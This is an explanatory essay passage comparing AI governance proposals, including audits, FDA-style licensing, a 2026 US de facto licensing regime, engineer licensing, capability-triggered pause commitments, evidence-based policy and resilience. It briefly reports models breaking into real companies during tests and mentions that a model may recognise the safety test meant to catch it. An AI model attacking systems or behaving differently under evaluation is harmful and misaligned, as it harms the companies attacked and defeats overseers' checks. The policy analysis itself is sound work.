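Rules can also undermine the values they are meant to serve. Guha and colleagues give the example of an employer that meets the four-fifths rule by removing the feature that best predicts job performance. The selection rates look better, but the employer now chooses worse candidates and may not treat anyone more fairly.

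Some experts would begin with incident reports and supervised outside audits. They oppose a new agency for all AI because at least eight federal agencies already have some authority over it. They also want legislators to define terms such as "dangerous capabilities" rather than leave companies to interpret them.

Incident reports come too late to prevent a sudden catastrophe. Auditors need agreed criteria, and the lack of them is one of the main objections to licensing. Guha and colleagues suggest the board that supervises American financial auditors as a model. That board expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected for 2022, but without it investors would not have known about them.

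### Licensing with the burden of proof on the developer

Tutt would have a federal agency approve certain algorithms before anyone could sell them, much as the FDA approves drugs. The developer would have to show that its product was safe and effective for its intended use. For example, a self-driving system might have to be as safe per mile as a typical 2012 car. The agency could also limit a system's approval to motorways and penalise anyone who used it elsewhere.

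The burden of proof matters only when the evidence is unclear. Suppose an agency tests 50 models. The tests clear 28, show that one is dangerous, and are inconclusive for the other 21. One of those 21 is also dangerous, but nobody knows which.

| Rule | Models kept off the market | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must prove safety | 22, including 20 harmless ones | 0 |
| The agency must prove danger | 1 | 1 |

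Better tests would reduce the number of unclear cases. If developers have to prove safety, the 21 whose models are stuck have a strong reason to pay for those tests. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) makes this argument from the history of medicine. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Fines are a weaker incentive because a rich company can budget for them. The best reply to the complaint that licensing has to wait for evidence is that licensing may produce that evidence.

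*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, discusses one licence for releasing a frontier model widely and another for developing it. The development licence might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each large training run. Someone can steal a model before its release, and a company may use one internally without selling it. The attacks on real companies during tests support the case for a development licence, because a release licence would not have covered them.

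Writing the standard is the hard part. A drug company chooses a disease and tests its drug on patients who have it, but a general-purpose model has no equivalent task to be tested on. The agency would also have to decide which updates need a new licence. According to Guha and colleagues, the FDA's median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018. If an AI agency took that long, a developer that finished a new model every four months would finish two more before the agency ruled on the first.

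Licensing could also protect large companies from competition. Bringing a new drug to market costs a median of about $1.1 billion, which few small firms can afford. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for AI licensing in 2023, and it is reasonable to be wary when a leading company asks for a requirement it can meet more easily than its rivals. Anderljung and colleagues want subsidies for small developers for this reason. They also thought licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023, and would reserve it for activities that could cause large-scale harm when other rules seem inadequate. Models have since broken into real companies, which makes the case for licensing considerably stronger.

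Licensing already exists for narrow medical models, so the question is how to improve it. *Regulating Black-Box Medicine*, a 2017 article by the law professor Nicholson Price, proposes that the FDA require developers to disclose the information behind their algorithms so that hospitals and insurers can evaluate them too. Their evaluations would add results from practice to the FDA's own review, but the proposal depends on hospitals doing monitoring that many still neglect.

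### A licensing system without a licensing law

The United States came close to licensing frontier models in 2026. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, calls the result licensing in practice.

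These events weaken one argument against licensing. Stanford HAI had warned that a licensing scheme would take months, if not years, to establish because it needs criteria, standards and a dedicated agency. In June, the government took a model off the market quickly because it already had the power to act and didn't wait for any of these.

A licence needs the missing parts to be fair to the developer and useful to everyone else. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell which test a model has to pass, or whether keeping two models off the market for 19 days made anyone safer. Export law is also a poor basis for these decisions, because its main purpose is to control what foreigners can obtain.

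Supporters of licensing can cite the episode to argue that if the government will act anyway, it should have to follow published standards, while opponents can cite it to argue that officials with this much discretion will use it unpredictably. The supporters' argument is stronger, because Congress can limit a power more easily once it has written the power into law. A statute could require the agency to name the danger, show the developer the evidence and decide within a fixed time. A court could hear sensitive evidence in private.

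Deployers should plan for a model to be withdrawn suddenly, whichever side is right. A hospital whose software relies on one general-purpose model should know how it would manage without that model for three weeks.

### Licensing the engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes licensing the people who build commercial AI products. Engineers would need standard training, must follow technical and ethical rules set largely by their own profession, and could lose their livelihood for careless work. If a manager wanted to release a bad product, an engineer could refuse and point to those rules.

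Her main example is the rush to build AI for COVID-19. Developers produced hundreds of tools within months, some in under four weeks. Reviewers later found basic errors in the tools' training and testing and concluded that none was ready for patients, but hospitals had already used some.

Professional rules could have prevented many of those errors. They might also have stopped Epic from using antibiotic orders as an input to a model meant to warn doctors before treatment. Such rules can forbid methods that experts already recognise as bad without anyone having to predict what an AI system will be able to do, which is an advantage over licensing models.

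The proposal helps much less with frontier models. If a model develops an ability that no accepted method would have detected, even an excellent engineer will miss it, and a disciplinary panel would have no standard to judge her by. Hundreds of people may also work on one model, so it would be hard to say whose licence should be at risk. Guha and colleagues cite some evidence from other occupations that stricter licensing brings diminishing improvements in quality. A modest requirement for people who build medical or credit models seems more promising than an oath for everyone who works on AI.

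### Commitments that depend on a capability

Developers and governments can also agree in advance on what to do if a model has a dangerous ability. A company might promise that if tests show its model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, it will not release the model until it has added specified safeguards. Someone who expects a model to have this ability next year and someone who thinks no model ever will can both accept the promise, because it doesn't restrict the company until the ability appears.

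Anthropic adopted a policy like this in 2023. It committed not to deploy models that showed potential for catastrophic misuse, and it sorted models into levels, with stricter precautions at each higher level. Guha and colleagues observed at the time that adding outside verification could easily turn such a policy into a licensing system.

These commitments depend on tests that can detect the ability, and the evidence is often unclear. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. That is reassuring about mid-2025 models, but a trial of this size could miss a substantial effect. If AI help doubled the success rate from 5% to 10%, the trial would have only about a one in five chance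 of finding a significant difference. An 80% chance would require more than 400 people in each group.

A company can change commitments it wrote itself. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that critics cited this decision in a November statement calling the company unsafe. There is a serious argument for the decision. A developer that pauses alone may lose customers and researchers to less careful rivals, and the dangerous model may arrive almost as soon. But the same was true when Anthropic made the commitments, and a commitment is of little use if the company drops it when it becomes hard to keep.

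Anthropic then slowed down anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

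Anthropic's six-week training delay was a real sacrifice for a company that had just gone public, and it counts against the view that commercial pressure makes any pause impossible. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Other companies can keep training, and Anthropic's own smaller-scale research continues. The delay may still be worthwhile if it makes the model harder to steal.

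The delay also shows that outsiders can check a commitment more easily than a decision. They could have checked whether Anthropic kept a promise to pause when a test gave a particular result, but they can't check whether six weeks is enough. To make such promises reliable, a legislature could set the triggers itself, apply them to every large developer, and have someone independent run the tests. Developers would then have less reason to fear being the only one to stop, at least within that country.

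### Asking for evidence first

Supporters of evidence-based policy think governments should know more about a risk before they adopt rules that are costly or hard to reverse. They ask about marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with a search engine or a library. Legislators would have panicked less about synthetic biology if they had considered marginal risk. This approach also directs attention to harms that AI is already causing, such as scams and biased decisions.

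Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding evidence is an old way to delay regulation. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They also argue that the available evidence is biased, because companies choose what to publish, researchers study what they can easily measure, and a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for or taken money from large technology companies. A good record doesn't rule out disaster either. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

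Casper and colleagues propose separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by making them register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

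A developer with no legal duty to collect that evidence may have good reason not to. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that a worried engineer's email can help the other side in a lawsuit. If the law requires every large developer to assess and record its risks, a company can no longer protect itself by writing nothing down. Courts could also compare its records with those of its competitors.

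Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine as of February 2025 and the United States only one, a government institute for testing AI. The United States has since made progress through state laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, and through the voluntary accord on outside auditors.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Casper and colleagues criticised a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors that called for a "high evidentiary standard" before any "highly committal policy". They found its milestones too vague. Supporters of evidence-based policy have since made more specific proposals, asking governments to encourage testing before release, require large developers to publish more about their safety practices, track harm after release, and protect independent researchers from lawsuits. Most of these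 measures would fit on the list of 15.

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, saying that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill that is mostly about disclosure. By November 2026, the state's advisers wanted baseline safety standards too.

Companies might call that a slippery slope. Casper and colleagues answer that if process rules lead to stricter ones, it will be because the evidence persuaded legislators. That is fair if legislators look at the evidence, but it is less reassuring when the government can act in secret, as it can under the US framework for early access to models. If a developer hands over a model for study, officials may use what they learn to block its release without anyone outside seeing the reasons.

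### Making society harder to damage

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. They doubt that developers can ensure safety through the model alone, because a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or phishing. Email filters and better login systems protect people wherever the message came from.

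The approach requires little knowledge of any particular model. A government can make DNA manufacturers screen their orders without knowing which chatbot a terrorist might use, and the rule would also stop a terrorist who used a textbook. It works even if a model's developers ignore the law. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that restricting advanced AI to a few companies would make everyone depend on those companies' security.

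However, resilience does little for someone harmed by a single decision. A faulty risk score can lead a parole board to keep a man in prison for an extra year, even if society as a whole copes well. Defences also take time to build. A hospital may need months to replace software that an attacker with a capable model may be able to exploit in an afternoon. Resilience is worth funding under almost any view of AI, but it can replace limits on models only if the danger grows slowly enough for defenders to keep up.

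### Preparing for rare disasters

The legal scholar Noam Kolt, in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, is less confident that society will have time to adapt. A black swan is an extreme event that is hard to predict but looks obvious afterwards. Kolt argues that regulators should anticipate large-scale harm from AI, use varied safeguards that can expand quickly, and keep experimenting with new ones. Kolt also wants regulators to give more weight to the worst outcomes when they compare costs and benefits.

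Diversity helps only if the safeguards fail for different reasons. Suppose a regulator has three, and each misses 20% of dangerous models. If they fail independently, all three will miss

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

of them. If all three rely on the same test, they may all miss the same 20%. An audit, a licence and a company's promise to pause can look like three layers of protection while depending on one test that a model may be able to recognise. DNA screening would be a better third layer than another review of the same results.

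Giving more weight to disasters can reverse a decision. For example, a rule that costs $2 billion a year and removes a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster would fail an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, because the expected saving is only $1 billion a year. A legislature that counts catastrophic losses at three times their dollar value, perhaps because a society can't easily recover from them, would adopt the rule. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the expected saving would be only $10 million a year, and the weight would have to exceed 200 to justify the rule.

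Nobody knows which of those probabilities is closer to the truth. In their earlier book *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected such estimates for artificial general intelligence because there is no past data to check them against. They are right that the numbers can look much more precise than they are. But a legislature that does nothing is also relying on an estimate of the risk, perhaps an unstated one. Kolt's approach is most useful for choosing cheap precautions that would help across a wide range of estimates, such as an emergency plan for shutting down a system that controls a power grid, and much less useful for decisions about expensive restrictions.

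### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some of these disputes are about facts. Researchers can measure how much a model helps a novice by running larger trials and repeating them as models improve. They can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. Another factual question is whether smaller incidents of the same kind would precede a major AI disaster. If so, incident reporting could give legislators time to act; otherwise, they need controls before release. Records of near misses would help answer this, but the question may stay open for a long time.

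Other disputes are about values. In the example of 50 models, making developers prove safety keeps 20 harmless models off the market to stop one dangerous one. Better research could reveal what those 20 models would have done for patients, or how many people the dangerous one might have killed, but legislators would still have to decide how to weigh a cure that comes a year late against a death that the delay prevents. Decisions about open models involve a similar choice, because publishing a model's parameters helps independent researchers and small companies but also gives criminals permanent access.

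Much of the remaining disagreement is about which institutions to trust. Guha and colleagues worry that large companies will shape a licensing agency to suit themselves. Casper and colleagues don't trust those companies to supply the evidence, and Sharma doubts both companies and government, so she relies on a profession that doesn't yet exist. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust any arrangement that puts control of advanced AI in a few hands.

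Institutions can earn some of that trust by making their decisions easier to check. Anthropic could say in advance which test results would end its pause on releases. The Commerce Department could publish its grounds for withdrawing a model and let a court review each withdrawal. Neither would have to reveal how to build a weapon, and people who disagree about how dangerous AI is could at least see whether the rules had been followed.
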